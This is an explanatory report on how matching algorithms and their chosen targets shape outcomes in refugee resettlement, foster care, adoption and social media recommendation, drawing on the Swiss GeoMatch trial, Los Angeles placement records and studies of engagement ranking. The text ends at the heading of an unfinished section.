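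Work can also leave refugees too little time for the English lessons that would lead to better jobs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Coggio, Wood and colleagues surveyed 66 recently arrived refugees around Chicago about their own progress in areas that refugees had helped to choose, including housing, health and a sense of belonging. Two-thirds had jobs. Most were not taking English classes in either round of the survey, and the reason they gave most often was lack of time, mainly because of work.

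This evidence does not prove that aiming at 90-day employment sends families to the wrong towns. The software chooses the town, and local staff and employers then determine the job. The 90-day target does little harm if the towns where refugees find work quickly are also the towns where they do well later, but these studies do not measure whether they are. Early work is also not always a mistake. The Migration Policy Institute cites a government study in which refugees who had been in the country for ten years had incomes roughly equal to those of the whole population.

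LIRS, a Lutheran resettlement agency, argued that the priority on rapid employment left many refugees without support once they had started work. Its *New American Cities* (2023) describes a pilot programme that the agency began in 2021 to help them advance.

### The American programme since 2025

Researchers built the American tools for a resettlement system that has largely disappeared. The United States admitted just over 100,000 refugees in fiscal year 2024, the most in thirty years. In January 2025 President Trump suspended admissions. The next month the State Department ended its agreements with all ten national resettlement agencies, according to Documented's *U.S. Dept. of State Ends Historical Agreement with Resettlement Agencies* (2025).

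In October 2025 the White House set a ceiling of 7,500 refugees for the fiscal year to September 2026, primarily for white South Africans. An emergency order in May 2026 raised the ceiling to 17,500, with most places still reserved for that group.

In October 2025, the White House also ordered the transfer of initial resettlement out of the State Department. Congress had assigned the department this work in 1980, according to the National Immigration Forum's *Fact Sheet*. The order kept the goal of "early economic self-sufficiency" and added assimilation, so any agency that takes over still has a reason to measure quick employment. However, the partners that used to collect the 90-day figures lost their agreements in 2025.

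### Two sets of places for the Swiss trial

Earlier estimates of what placement software could achieve came from simulations on past records. The Swiss State Secretariat for Migration ran the first randomised trial of such software between January 2020 and June 2023. It included people who had received protection in Switzerland, had gone through the fast-track asylum procedure and had no family or medical reason to live in a particular canton. The main analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with complete records. Each case is a person or a family, and most were single people. The adults were 28 years old on average, 84% were men and 54% came from Afghanistan.

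When an officer entered a case, the computer randomly chose whether the recommendation would come from GeoMatch or from a procedure that resembled normal practice. Swiss officials normally distribute such cases in proportion to the cantons' populations and spread the main nationalities evenly, without considering where each person might find work. The control procedure therefore picked a canton at random from those with room. Officers saw the same screen either way, and neither they nor the refugees knew which method had produced the recommendation. The officers followed about 97% of the recommendations.

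The researchers also had to prevent the two groups from competing for places. If GeoMatch had filled the cantons with the most jobs, the control cases would have ended up in the others, and the comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. They therefore split the quotas into two identical sets, so if a canton had room for 20 Afghan cases, each group got ten places. This meant the trial measured the benefit of choosing better which people went to each canton, rather than of sending more people to Zurich.

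The Swiss government chose the target, which is the share of months refugees spend in work over their first three years. Unlike a count of people in work on one day, this measure is higher when a job starts early and lasts. It does not distinguish one long job from several short ones, and it does not include pay.

### Longer jobs after a slow first year

Refugees in the control group worked for 22.3% of the first three years, or about eight months. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points (about 10% in relative terms), or roughly three and a half weeks of extra work.

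| Outcome, by case | Control group | Effect of GeoMatch | 95% confidence interval | In the registered plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years | 22.3% | +2.2 points | 0.05 to 4.3 | Yes, as the main outcome |
| Any work within three years | 60.9% | +2.3 points | −1.6 to 6.1 | Yes |
| An adult in work in month 36 | 47.7% | +5.2 points | 1.1 to 9.2 | No |
| A single job of at least six months | 40.2% | +5.6 points | 1.5 to 9.6 | No |
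| An open-ended contract at three years | 34.7% | +4.5 points | 0.5 to 8.4 | No |
| Time until the first job | 25.3 months | −0.8 months | −1.7 to 0.2 | No |

The evidence that GeoMatch helped refugees is strongest for lasting jobs. It may also have helped more people find some work, or find it sooner, but those estimates are too uncertain to tell. Counting everyone who had held a job, however briefly, would have missed most of the benefit.

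The two groups had almost the same employment rates throughout the first year, and the gap then widened until the end of the third year. Refugees in Switzerland start work slowly, and the control group worked for only 7% of the first year. If the researchers had stopped after 12 months, they would have concluded that the software made no difference. A 90-day measure would have been nearly useless, because hardly anyone had a job by then.

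The researchers registered their plan in March 2023, three years after the trial began but before they received any employment data. This limited their freedom to pick a flattering main outcome afterwards. The plan did not include the results for month 36, long jobs and contracts. Examining many extra outcomes will turn up some apparent effects by chance, so these results need confirmation, although they are consistent with one another.

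The main result is only just distinguishable from zero. When Bansak and colleagues counted each adult separately instead of averaging within families, the gain was 1.95 points, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 4.01. By chance, 8.5% of the control cases went to the canton that GeoMatch would have recommended. Adjusting for these cases and for the recommendations that officers overruled raises the main estimate slightly, to 2.5 points.

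The software was cheap enough to run that even a small gain in employment would cover its running cost. The researchers assume that it costs 50 Swiss francs per adult to run and that each extra month of work is worth 1,950 francs to the government, mostly in lower support payments. The individual estimate of 1.95 points corresponds to 0.70 extra months of work, worth about 1,365 francs, or 27 times the running cost. This ratio excludes development costs and is as uncertain as the estimate it is based on.

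### Training data from before the pandemic

The trial began a few weeks before Covid-19 reached Switzerland. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for cases placed in 2020 and 2021, but 3.9 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 6.7) for those placed in 2022 and 2023. Bansak and colleagues attribute the difference to distribution shift. The first models were trained to predict which people would do well in which cantons, using data from before the pandemic, when restaurants and hotels were open. Many refugees find their first jobs there, and hiring in hospitality slumped after the government closed the restaurants.

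The predictions support this explanation. GeoMatch ranked the 26 cantons for each adult by predicted employment, and throughout the trial it placed people in cantons near the top of their lists. People placed after the pandemic went on to work more if they were in higher-ranked cantons, but for those placed during it, rank made almost no difference within the upper half of the list, where GeoMatch made most of its placements.

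A general shortage of jobs does not easily explain the weak results, because the control group worked for about 22% of the three years in both periods. However, the comparison between periods is less certain than the main result. The researchers warned in their registered plan that the pandemic might weaken the predictions, but they did not specify this analysis. If the software had worked equally well in both periods, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time with the researchers' statistical adjustments and 7% without them.

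The three-year target made the problem harder to correct. The researchers retrained the models about every three months, but nobody placed in 2020 had a complete three-year record until 2023, so the models could not learn from the full results of the pandemic until the trial was nearly over. Bansak and colleagues suggest that future versions use earlier outcomes as surrogates for the three-year result to adapt sooner.

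The trial suggests a smaller benefit than the simulation that had helped make such tools attractive. That simulation, run in 2018 with Swiss data, predicted that the software would raise employment in the third year from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 points, while the closest figure from the trial is 4.6 points. Bansak and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. The simulation placed a whole year's arrivals at once, used more information about each person and could send more members of a nationality to the cantons where they tended to do well. The trial's rules prevented it from concentrating nationalities in this way, even though earlier Swiss research had found large benefits from living where people speak a familiar language.

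Choosing the highest of many uncertain predictions also tends to overstate the expected result, as in the example of the 100 homes. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem after the pandemic, when the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points and the actual gain was 3.9.

### Untested goals and unasked preferences

Bansak and colleagues compared GeoMatch with a random draw from the available cantons, not with a version that maximised another outcome, such as early employment or wages. The trial therefore shows that software aimed at three years of employment can increase employment over that period, but it does not show that this target works better than the American one or that a 90-day target would have done harm.

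The trial also provides little evidence about fit beyond employment. The Swiss register doesn't record wages, so we don't know how well the extra jobs paid. The law restricts moves between cantons, so low movement is not evidence that people were happy where they were. Only 5.4% of control cases had a member living outside the original canton at some point in the three years, and GeoMatch did not detectably change that share.

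Neither procedure asked refugees where they wanted to live. Swiss officials consider personal circumstances only in narrow cases, such as close family ties or health needs. Bansak and colleagues argue that a refugee who knew nothing about their own circumstances would prefer the job prospects under GeoMatch, because employment improved across most of the range and not just for a few people. This is a reasonable argument about jobs, but someone might still accept a lower chance of work to live near friends or a mosque. Schemes that match refugees by preference have been proposed, but Bansak and Paulson explain that agencies have not used them because there is no systematic data on preferences.

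Separate quotas stopped the two groups from competing for places, but not for jobs. If a refugee whom GeoMatch sent to Bern took a job that a control case in Bern would otherwise have had, the trial's results would show a gain even though total employment had not changed. With about 2,000 cases spread over 26 cantons and more than three years, this effect was probably small. It could be larger if a government used the software for everyone.

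### Too many arrivals at the best offices

After an agency assigns a family to a town, local staff help them find housing, enrol the children in school, learn the bus routes and look for jobs. Staff can't move between towns, so when many families arrive in one town at once, some have to wait for help even if offices elsewhere are quiet.

An annual quota does not stop families from arriving faster than an office can help them. For example, an office might have a quota of 100 families and enough staff to help two a week. If two families arrive each week for 50 weeks, nobody waits. If the software sends ten a week for the first ten weeks, the office still meets its quota, but 80 families are waiting at the end of the tenth week, and the last of them will wait another 40 weeks. About two-thirds of the families will pass the 90-day mark before anyone helps them.

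Bansak, Lee and colleagues worked with Global Refuge, one of the national agencies, to build this problem into the placement software. The backlog at an office at the end of each period is

b(t) = max(0, b(t − 1) + z(t) − s(t)),

where z(t) is the number of cases that arrive and s(t) is the number that staff can start helping. The objective then has three parts:

predicted employment − α · (placements over quota) − γ · (average backlog).

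The agency chooses α and γ to reflect how much it wants to avoid exceeding quotas and making families wait. One version of the software applies these preferences by lowering an office's score in proportion to its current backlog. Suppose a family has a 45% chance of finding work in one town, where eight families are waiting, and a 40% chance in another, where one is. If the software subtracts one point for each waiting family, the scores become 37 and 39, and the family goes to the second town.

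The researchers tested the method on 3,819 cases that the agency had placed in 2015 through 45 local offices. About 70% of the cases had relatives or friends in the country and had to be placed near them, so the software could choose locations only for the rest.

| Placement method | Predicted employment | Placements over quota | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's actual placements | 37.3% | 0 | 227 |
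| Software that simulates arrivals from last year's records | 45.0% | 108 | 180 |
| Software that learns from this year's arrivals | 44.6% | 71 | 151 |

Predicted employment was higher and queues were shorter under both programs than under the staff's placements. The program that learned as the year went on had the shortest queues, because the mix of arrivals changed between years, making last year's records a poor guide. The figure for the actual placements is zero only because the researchers did not know the original quotas and used the numbers that the agency had placed. They also warn that officers may have made some choices for good reasons that are not in the data, such as a missing service at a particular office.

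Bansak and Paulson had already found that offices' workloads can be balanced with little loss in predicted employment. In their simulation of another year's arrivals, software that maximised only employment left some offices overloaded at times and others idle. Adding a penalty for waiting cut total waiting time by 88% and idle time by 76%, while predicted employment fell by only 2%. The loss was probably small because many families would have done almost as well in another town, as Ahani and colleagues noticed at HIAS.

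These figures may understate the harm of ignoring queues. In the model built with Global Refuge, a family's predicted chance of work stays the same whether it waits a day or six months for help. The predictions are based on past years, when officers tried to spread the workload. If software sends many families at once to the town with the best record, those families may not get the prompt help that produced that record.

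## Speed, numbers and lasting matches in foster care and adoption

Foster care agencies work under more time pressure than refugee agencies, because a child who has just left an unsafe home needs somewhere to sleep that night. Speed is therefore part of the intended outcome, not only a proxy for it. Agencies also want the child to stay in one foster home until they can return to their parents or move to a permanent family. The most detailed evidence on whether these aims conflict comes from Los Angeles. It suggests that children gain more when caseworkers can choose homes from a wider area than when they wait for more homes to become available.

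### Too few homes and no time to wait

More than half a million American children go through foster care every year, most of them because of abuse, neglect or abandonment. Route Fifty's *Maryland turns to tech to improve foster care outcomes for children* (2026) gives an estimate of 57 licensed foster homes for every 100 children who need one. When staff can't find a home, some children sleep on cots in child welfare offices. In Indiana, 228 children stayed in an office for more than 23 hours in 2025, according to agency data in Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026).

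*Who Gets Placed Where and Why?* (Robinson-Cortés, 2021) describes how this shortage affects caseworkers in Los Angeles County, which has the largest foster care system in the country. A caseworker may know that a child will leave home in a few days, but can't reserve a foster home in advance because another child would go without it. Emergency homes and shelters take children at any hour but are suited only to stays of a few days. In the county's records, 86% of placements involved no wait.

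Under California law, caseworkers should place children with relatives where possible, look for homes near the child's school and family, and try to keep siblings together. The law has no rule for weighing these aims, and caseworkers may depart from them in the child's interest. Several caseworkers told Robinson-Cortés that the ideal placement often did not exist because there were too few homes.

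Placements usually break down because the child and the foster family can't live together. The child may have behavioural problems that the family is not prepared for, or may clash with the family's own children. Robinson-Cortés cites research that links the number of moves in childhood to depression, smoking and criminal convictions in adulthood. This research doesn't establish how much of the harm comes from moving, because children with the most severe difficulties are probably both harder to keep in one home and more likely to struggle later. In *A Dynamic Matching Framework for Faster Child Adoptions* (2024), the economist Terence Highsmith cites paediatric research that disruption damages children's health, and writes that most caseworkers concentrate on finding matches that will last. They also have a practical reason to do so, since a child whose placement fails becomes their next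 urgent case.

### How 2,358 placements ended

With a court's permission, Robinson-Cortés studied confidential records of every child whom the county placed in January and February 2011. The records covered 2,087 children and 2,358 placements.

| How the placement ended | Share of placements | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| The child moved to another foster home | 50.9% | 74 days |
| The child left for a permanent home | 42.4% | 223 days |
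| The child came of age | 5.2% | 232 days |
| Still going when the records stopped | 1.5% | – |

Robinson-Cortés counts every move between foster homes as a disruption. A child who goes from a stranger's home to an aunt's would count as a failure, even if the caseworker wanted the move. The shares also describe placements rather than children, so a child who moved several times in those two months appears more than once. A manager who looked only at the number of placements would see each of the 1,201 disruptions as a chance to add another.

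Length of stay is a poor substitute for the number of placements as a measure of success. Suppose one child goes home after 60 days because the mother has recovered from an illness, and another spends 400 days with a family that then gives up. The second placement lasted longer, but the first served the purpose of foster care. A long stay is usually a good outcome for a housing office, but a foster care agency needs to know why each stay ended.

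Robinson-Cortés estimated the priorities of Los Angeles caseworkers from their choices. The caseworkers seem to have favoured placements that were likely to lead to a permanent home and unlikely to break down. Whether a placement was going to end in a permanent home or a breakdown, they preferred it to end sooner. This makes sense even for breakdowns, since a placement that is going to fail does less good the longer it lasts.

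### Allowing for the caseworkers' judgement

To find out whether other choices would have worked better, Robinson-Cortés had to predict how children would have fared in homes where they never lived. This is the problem of selective labels, and caseworkers' skill makes it worse. For example, if caseworkers send only the calmest children to distant homes, the records will make distance look less harmful than it is.

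Robinson-Cortés dealt with this by modelling the choices and the outcomes together.

1. The model groups the children and homes that one office matched on one day. A child who went to a relative forms a separate group, because the law left the caseworker no real choice. This gives 1,467 groups, with 8,900 possible pairs of child and home.
2. For each pair, the model estimates how soon the placement would break down and how soon the child would leave for a permanent home. The estimates depend on the child's age, the type of home and the distance to school. They also depend on two hidden factors, one for each ending, which stand for whatever the caseworker could see and the researcher could not.
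3. The model assumes that caseworkers chose the combination of placements with the highest total value, much as the housing program does.
4. A search then finds the settings that best explain both the caseworkers' choices and what happened to the children.

In the model, an office's decision to send a child to a distant home when a nearer one was free is evidence that the caseworkers had a good reason that is missing from the file. The model can separate such reasons from the effect of distance because the homes available vary from day to day. A child who needs a home on Monday may have three to choose from, while a similar child on Tuesday has only one, so the caseworker's judgement does not affect Tuesday's outcome.

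The method assumes that each day's mix of children and homes is unrelated to the hidden factors. It would give wrong results if, for example, the busiest days also brought the most troubled children.

According to the estimates, each extra mile between the foster home and the school raises the chance of disruption by about 0.4 percentage points, and each extra year of the child's age by 1.4 points. The chance of disruption was about 32 points higher in homes recruited by the county or a non-profit agency than in relatives' homes.

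### A wider area or a longer wait

The county made about 40 placements a day across 19 regional offices, and more than a third were with relatives. The average office therefore matched only one or two children a day with homes outside the family, which left it little choice of matches.

The county could give caseworkers more choice by waiting until several children and homes were available, or by matching children across all 19 offices at once. Robinson-Cortés simulated both policies, with waits of up to 15 days.

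| | Each office separately, every day | All offices together, every day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a placement breaks down | 52.6% | 48.4% |
| Placements per child | 2.11 | 1.94 |
| Average distance from foster home to school | 20.4 miles | 9.5 miles |

The second row is calculated from the first, using the same formula as for the housing office's returning families. Pooling the offices cuts the number of placements by 8%, or about 17 for every 100 children. Waiting achieved almost nothing and left children without a foster home for longer.

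Shorter distances account for most of the benefit. Pooling brings the average home 10.9 miles closer to school. At 0.4 percentage points a mile, this would lower the chance of disruption by about 4.4 points, close to the simulated fall of 4.2.

Geography probably also explains why waiting helped so little. Suppose an office in the north of the county has a northern child and an available home in the south, while the southern office has a southern child and an available home in the north. Both children end up far from school if the offices work separately, but both can stay close if the offices work together. If the northern office instead waits a week and collects five northern children and five southern homes, it can match them in 120 ways, but every one sends all five children across the county.

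These results come from a model, not a trial, and the records are from 2011. The model leaves out siblings, although keeping them together is one of the law's aims. It also leaves out caseworkers' travel, which might increase if the children assigned to them were spread across the county.

A more important limit is that delay in this model has only one benefit, a larger pool of children and homes. In practice, an extra day might let a caseworker phone the school or introduce the child to the family. Careful work of this kind made the housing office's slower placements last longer, but the simulation can't represent it. The study therefore gives good reason not to make children wait just to enlarge the pool, but it doesn't show that hurried work is harmless.

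Finding relatives may help at least as much as pooling offices. When Robinson-Cortés simulated 25% more placements with relatives, the chance of disruption fell from 52.6% to between 45.8% and 47.8%, depending on whether the foster homes these children would have used stay open to others. The simulation assumes that the extra relatives would do as well as the existing ones, which is optimistic if caseworkers had already found the most willing and capable. A similar increase in homes from non-profit agencies made little difference.

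Placing children quickly could harm them if it leaves too little time to find relatives. If a caseworker has to place a child tonight but doesn't find a willing aunt until next week, the child may have to move again. Software could help by speeding up the search. In early 2026 Maryland, which has about 3,800 young people in care, announced a partnership with the software company Binti for a tool that helps staff find caregivers. Route Fifty mentions a 2020 study in which children placed with relatives or close friends did better in work and education as adults.

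### Two ways to search for an adoptive family

Adoption gives agencies more time, because the child is usually already in foster care during the search. On 30 September 2024, 70,421 of the 328,947 children in American foster care were waiting for an adoptive family. *Search and Matching for Adoption from Foster Care* (Dierks, Olberg and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of finding a family.

Most agencies use family-driven search, in which the caseworker emails an announcement about a child to registered families and interested families reply. A young child may attract hundreds of replies, while an older or disabled child may attract hardly any. Florida requires staff to rate every family that responds, and a manager there told the researchers that the agency dreaded announcing a "cute" young child. In caseworker-driven search, the caseworker picks suitable families and contacts them one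 after another, sometimes with the help of software.

A search wastes less effort when a caseworker contacts families one at a time than when families enquire about a child themselves. If 20 families enquire about one child, 19 will be disappointed. If each family the caseworker contacts has a 40% chance of being a good match, the search takes 2.5 contacts on average.

But easier searching may also make families more selective. A couple who lose little by waiting may turn down a ten-year-old in the hope of a call about a toddler. Dierks and colleagues built a mathematical model to see which effect is larger, in which children and families come and go and each family decides whom it would accept. In the model, caseworker-driven search can leave some people better off than family-driven search does and no one worse off, but they proved that the reverse is impossible. The better method can vary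 from child to child, but if families are impatient enough, every child does better when caseworkers lead the search.

In the model, recruiting more families can make children worse off under family-driven search, presumably because each family then has a smaller chance of success, so fewer think it worth replying. This can't happen in the model when caseworkers lead the search.

Dierks and colleagues then studied a Florida agency that switched to caseworker-driven search in 2018, using a technology platform. They used records of nearly 10,000 children across the state to estimate how age, disability and other traits affect the time to adoption, and then to predict how many of the agency's 300 or so children would have found families within three years under the usual methods. The actual number was 44.9% higher. In a second analysis, the agency's adoption rate among children still waiting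 was 54% higher than elsewhere in the state.

The researchers do not attribute the whole difference to the search method, because agencies also differ in other ways. An agency with more experienced staff might do better with any method. An experiment they cite, with over 1,000 children, gives stronger evidence that active searching helps. In it, specialist recruiters made an adoptive placement 1.7 times as likely. But those recruiters did far more work on each case than an ordinary caseworker could, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the search method either.

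Both Florida results measure how many adoptions took place and how soon. They are better proxies than a count of placements, because in most states a family has to foster the child for about six months before the adoption becomes final. Some poor matches will fail in that time and are never counted as adoptions. But an adoption that breaks down five years later still counts as a success.

Even so, a gain this large leaves room for a much higher failure rate. Suppose that 5 of every 100 adoptions under the old method eventually fail, leaving 95 that last. If the new method produces 145 adoptions instead of 100, fewer will last only if more than a third of them fail. This comparison is reassuring only if the new method caused the increase.

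### Family-Match and unwilling families

The best-known tool for caseworker-driven search is Family-Match. Thea Ramirez, a former social worker, developed it at her non-profit Adoption-Share with Gian Gonzaga, who had managed the algorithms at the dating site eharmony. It scores how compatible a child and a family are likely to be. According to the Associated Press, the scores draw on more than 250 pieces of sensitive information about children and families.

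Two of the news agency's journalists, Ho and Burke (2023), investigated Family-Match using interviews and hundreds of public records. In *Does an AI tool help boost adoptions?*, they reported that Virginia and Georgia dropped the tool after trial runs that produced only one or two adoptions a year. Tennessee ended its pilot before launch because of technical problems. Social workers in Florida, Georgia and Virginia said the tool was not useful and often led them to families who were unwilling to adopt the child.

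Ramirez declined an interview but replied by email that Family-Match was "a valuable tool and helpful to users actively using it". Florida agencies also told the reporters that it helped them reach a wider range of prospective parents.

One or two adoptions a year is few for a statewide tool, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many searches staff ran and how many adoptions they would have arranged without the tool. The favourable reports from Florida lack the same information. Neither the figure nor the reports show whether the matches lasted, which is what a compatibility score is supposed to predict.

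The complaint about unwilling families points to a problem with ranking families by compatibility alone. Suppose that one family has a 5% chance of agreeing to adopt and, if it agrees, a 90% chance of a lasting match. Another has a 50% chance of agreeing and, if it agrees, a 70% chance of a lasting match. A tool that ranks by compatibility puts the first family on top, although its chance of a lasting adoption is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, against 35% for the second. The tool's score measures fit but ignores whether a placement will happen, which is the opposite of the problem with counting placements.

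An agency's decision to keep the tool is weak evidence that it works. Months after Georgia quit, Ramirez met one of the governor's staff and, at a statehouse hearing, asked for $250,000 to expand the programme. In July 2023 the state signed a new agreement to use Family-Match, this time for free. In Florida a charitable foundation paid for the tool until October 2022, and a year later the state awarded Adoption-Share a $350,000 contract.

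Testimonials are no better as evidence. Dierks and colleagues quote an adoptive father from a video that Adoption-Share posted online. After more than two years of applying for children and being told he wasn't chosen, he found his son within weeks of joining a caseworker-driven platform. His account shows how hard family-driven search can be on a parent, but a promotional video is unlikely to feature families who joined the platform and were never contacted.

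### Putting a price on a month's wait

Highsmith's framework for adoption takes both fit and willingness into account. It measures a child's benefit from a home by persistence, meaning that the placement does not break down before the adoption is final. The framework then subtracts a cost for every month that the child has waited. If the child arrives in month t and joins home h in month k, the value is

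U(h) − (k − t) · w,

where U(h) is the benefit of the home and w is the cost of one month's wait.

Suppose a placement available today has a 70% chance of lasting, and one with an 85% chance will become available in three months. If the agency sets w at 4 points a month, the later placement is worth 85 − 12 = 73, so it is better to wait. At 6 points a month it is worth 67, and the child should move now. The two are equal at 5 points. Like the weights in the housing office's fit score, w is a value judgement, here about how much chance of a lasting placement to give up to spare a child a month of waiting. Agencies that maximise only speed have in effect set w very high.

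Families in the framework can also gain by waiting. A family may decline a child it would have done well with because it expects one it would prefer to come along next month. Highsmith proposes matching rules under which a family never prefers a later offer to an earlier one, so its best strategy is to accept the first. Pennsylvania once had a milder version of this policy, under which a family that turned down a child had to wait thirty days for the next proposal.

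The rules sacrifice some fairness. Highsmith proves that they can't also rule out cases where a child and a family would both rather have each other than what they got. They can rule this out only for families that have received a match, which leaves some willing families unmatched for a time.

To apply the rules, an agency needs to know how much each family would value each child. Asking directly would give families a reason to misstate their wishes, so the agency asks only which children a family would accept and predicts the rest. In simulations based on national data, the rules produced at least 25% more placements than the current decentralised approach, even with rough predictions. Teenagers and children with disabilities, who usually wait longest, also gained in the scenarios where families were reluctant to take them.

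The size of this benefit depends on why families refuse. If they decline because they hope for a younger child, discouraging refusals will get more children adopted. But some families decline because they know they could not cope, and penalising refusals might push them into a match that fails. A fall of a fifth in the share of placements that last, for example from 80% to 64%, would cancel out a 25% rise in placements. Families can still rule out children in advance under Highsmith's rules, which reduces this danger, but they may not recognise a poor match until they hear about a particular child.

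### Indiana's matching pilot

Indiana is now building its own matching algorithm. In May 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered $6 million for states and tribes to test predictive analytics, meaning statistical predictions from agency records. ACF (2026) said the tools would help children who truly need a placement to receive one quickly. According to StateScoop, ten jurisdictions won about $600,000 each. Indiana's three-year pilot began on 30 September.

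The state's own notice, from Indiana DCS (2026), the Department of Child Services, lists five uses for the money:

- developing predictive risk models suited to local data and needs
- training staff to use them responsibly
- setting up governance and quality checks
- involving communities
- evaluating the outcomes and sharing the lessons

This list repeats the federal announcement almost word for word and does not include lasting placements. Officials have been more specific in public. Focal News reports that the algorithm will use patterns in past successful placements to match children with families, and that staff will review its suggestions and overrule any that seem unsuitable. Harmony Gist, the department's chief of staff, described current placement decisions as unstructured and based on intuition. The director, Jennifer Dorfmeyer, said the tool would help staff make "quicker, more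 data-informed decisions".

ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) lists better placement stability and long-term matches as one of seven areas of particular interest, along with tasks such as screening hotline calls and balancing staff workloads. Applicants for these federal grants choose their own goal, propose the outcomes and explain how they will measure them.

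The terms do set one number as a national goal, a ratio of one available foster home to every child who needs one. More homes would give caseworkers more choice, which helped in Los Angeles. But the ratio doesn't measure where the homes are or which children the families will accept. A county with 100 children and 100 homes meets the target even if most of the children are teenagers and most of the families want babies. A county can also reach the target by taking fewer children into care, which is good for children who are safe at home but dangerous for those who are not.

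Indiana's ratio has been getting worse. In October 2026 nearly 11,500 of its children were living away from home, slightly fewer than in January 2025, but the number of foster homes had fallen faster. In these conditions almost any tool that speeds up placement will look useful. To find out whether it also improves fit, the department would need to record several things for each child:

- when the child needed a home and when they moved in
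- which homes were free that day, how the algorithm ranked them, which one staff chose and why
- when each placement ended and for what reason, with planned moves to relatives or siblings kept separate from breakdowns
- how far the child lived from school, whether siblings stayed together and what the child thought of the home

The second item would reveal gaps caused by selective labels, for example if caseworkers have always sent teenagers to group homes. The third would stop the department from counting a quick return to the parents as an unsuccessful placement because it was short.

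Without a comparison group, even complete records could not show the algorithm's effect. The department could show staff the algorithm's rankings for a random half of the children, but both halves would compete for the same homes. The Swiss refugee trial avoided this problem by dividing the places in advance. Indiana could instead introduce the algorithm in one part of the state at a time, in random order.

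A simple trial would need roughly 2,450 placements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disruptions from 52% to 48%, about the size of the benefit from pooling in Los Angeles. A gradual introduction by area would need more, because children in the same area share staff and homes. The department would also have to keep following children after the grant ends in 2029. The time it takes to find a bed is known the same night, but in Los Angeles, half of the placements that led to a permanent home took more than 223 days to do so.

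## Clicks, matches and user benefit in recommendation systems

Recommendation systems choose which posts, videos, jobs or people to show to users. Most of them favour whatever they predict will get the most engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes and watch time. They rarely have to wait for this data. A video platform can record within seconds whether someone pressed play, while a foster care agency may wait most of a year to learn whether a placement worked. The largest recommendation systems have billions of records to learn from, but a click doesn't show whether the user was glad to have clicked.

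### From predicted clicks to a ranked feed

A social media feed predicts and scores much as a placement system does, but then sorts posts by score instead of assigning them. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet in April 2023. These included retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on the tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

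The platform then combines the predictions into one number, typically a weighted sum:

score = w1 · p1 + w2 · p2 + w3 · p3 + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. The post with the highest score ranks first. In this invented example, the order of two posts depends on the weights for a like, a reply and a long look.

| | Like | Reply | Long look | Score with weights 1, 10, 5 | Score with weights 1, 2, 1 |
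|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| A political argument | 5% | 4% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.23 |

The political argument ranks first under the first set of weights and second under the other. More data would make the six percentages more accurate, but it would not determine how much a reply is worth compared with a like.

The percentages come from past behaviour, which depends partly on what the platform put first. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people looked at copies of a popular Reddit feed in which the same post appeared in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of engagement by about 40%, although people thought it just as relevant, trustworthy and good. If 20% of people engaged with the post at the top, about 13% would do so lower down. Unless its designers correct for position, a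 model trained on records of past behaviour will score some posts too highly because they appeared near the top.

Researchers often repeat the mistake when they test new systems. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) criticises the standard test, which checks whether a system can predict the items that people clicked in old records. These records have selective labels, because people could click only on items they were shown, so a system that found something better would fail the test.

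### Why engagement never favours the niche item

Even perfectly measured engagement can miss a great deal of value. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows this with a model in which a platform offers a user two items on every visit, and the user picks one or does something else.

A popular item has the same basic value to everyone, which is 1 in the main example. A niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to a small share p of users, its fans, and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is zero. Doing something else is also worth zero. Each option's value on a given visit includes a random amount too, and the user takes the option with the highest total. If the two items have basic values a and b, the standard choice model used in the paper gives

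chance of engagement = (e^a + e^b) / (1 + e^a + e^b)

expected value to the user = ln(1 + e^a + e^b).

If one in every 1,000 users is a fan, p is 0.001 and a niche item is worth 999 to the fan. These values give the following results for a single visit.

| Items shown | User | Chance of engagement | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | Anyone | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | Not a fan | 75.5% | 1.41 |
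| One popular, one niche | Fan | Almost 100% | 999 |

The platform can identify the fans only by showing people niche items. It also discounts later visits. With a discount factor of 0.99, each visit counts 1% less than the one before, so all visits together count as much as 100 visits today.

Showing a niche item once to 1,000 users loses about 89 engagements among the 999 who aren't fans. It identifies one fan, who was already engaging on 84.5% of visits and can now engage on nearly all of them, a gain of at most 15.5 engagements over all future visits. A platform that maximises engagement will therefore never show the niche item. Besbes and colleagues prove that this holds for any discount factor below 1, as long as fans are rare enough.

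The same trial has a very different result when measured by value to users. The other 999 users lose about 455 units in total, while the fan gains about 997 units on every later visit.

Besbes and colleagues therefore propose a mixed policy. The platform starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item, and updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a fan. Once that estimate falls below p, the platform shows only popular items. When fans are very rare, the trial ends the first time a user passes over the niche item. Users who aren't fans pick the niche item about 9% of the time, so their trial lasts 1.1 visits on average.

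| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The short trial reduces engagement less when the platform gives more weight to the future. At a discount factor of 0.99, the mixed policy produces 0.12% less engagement and 53% more value.

### The assumptions behind the 53%

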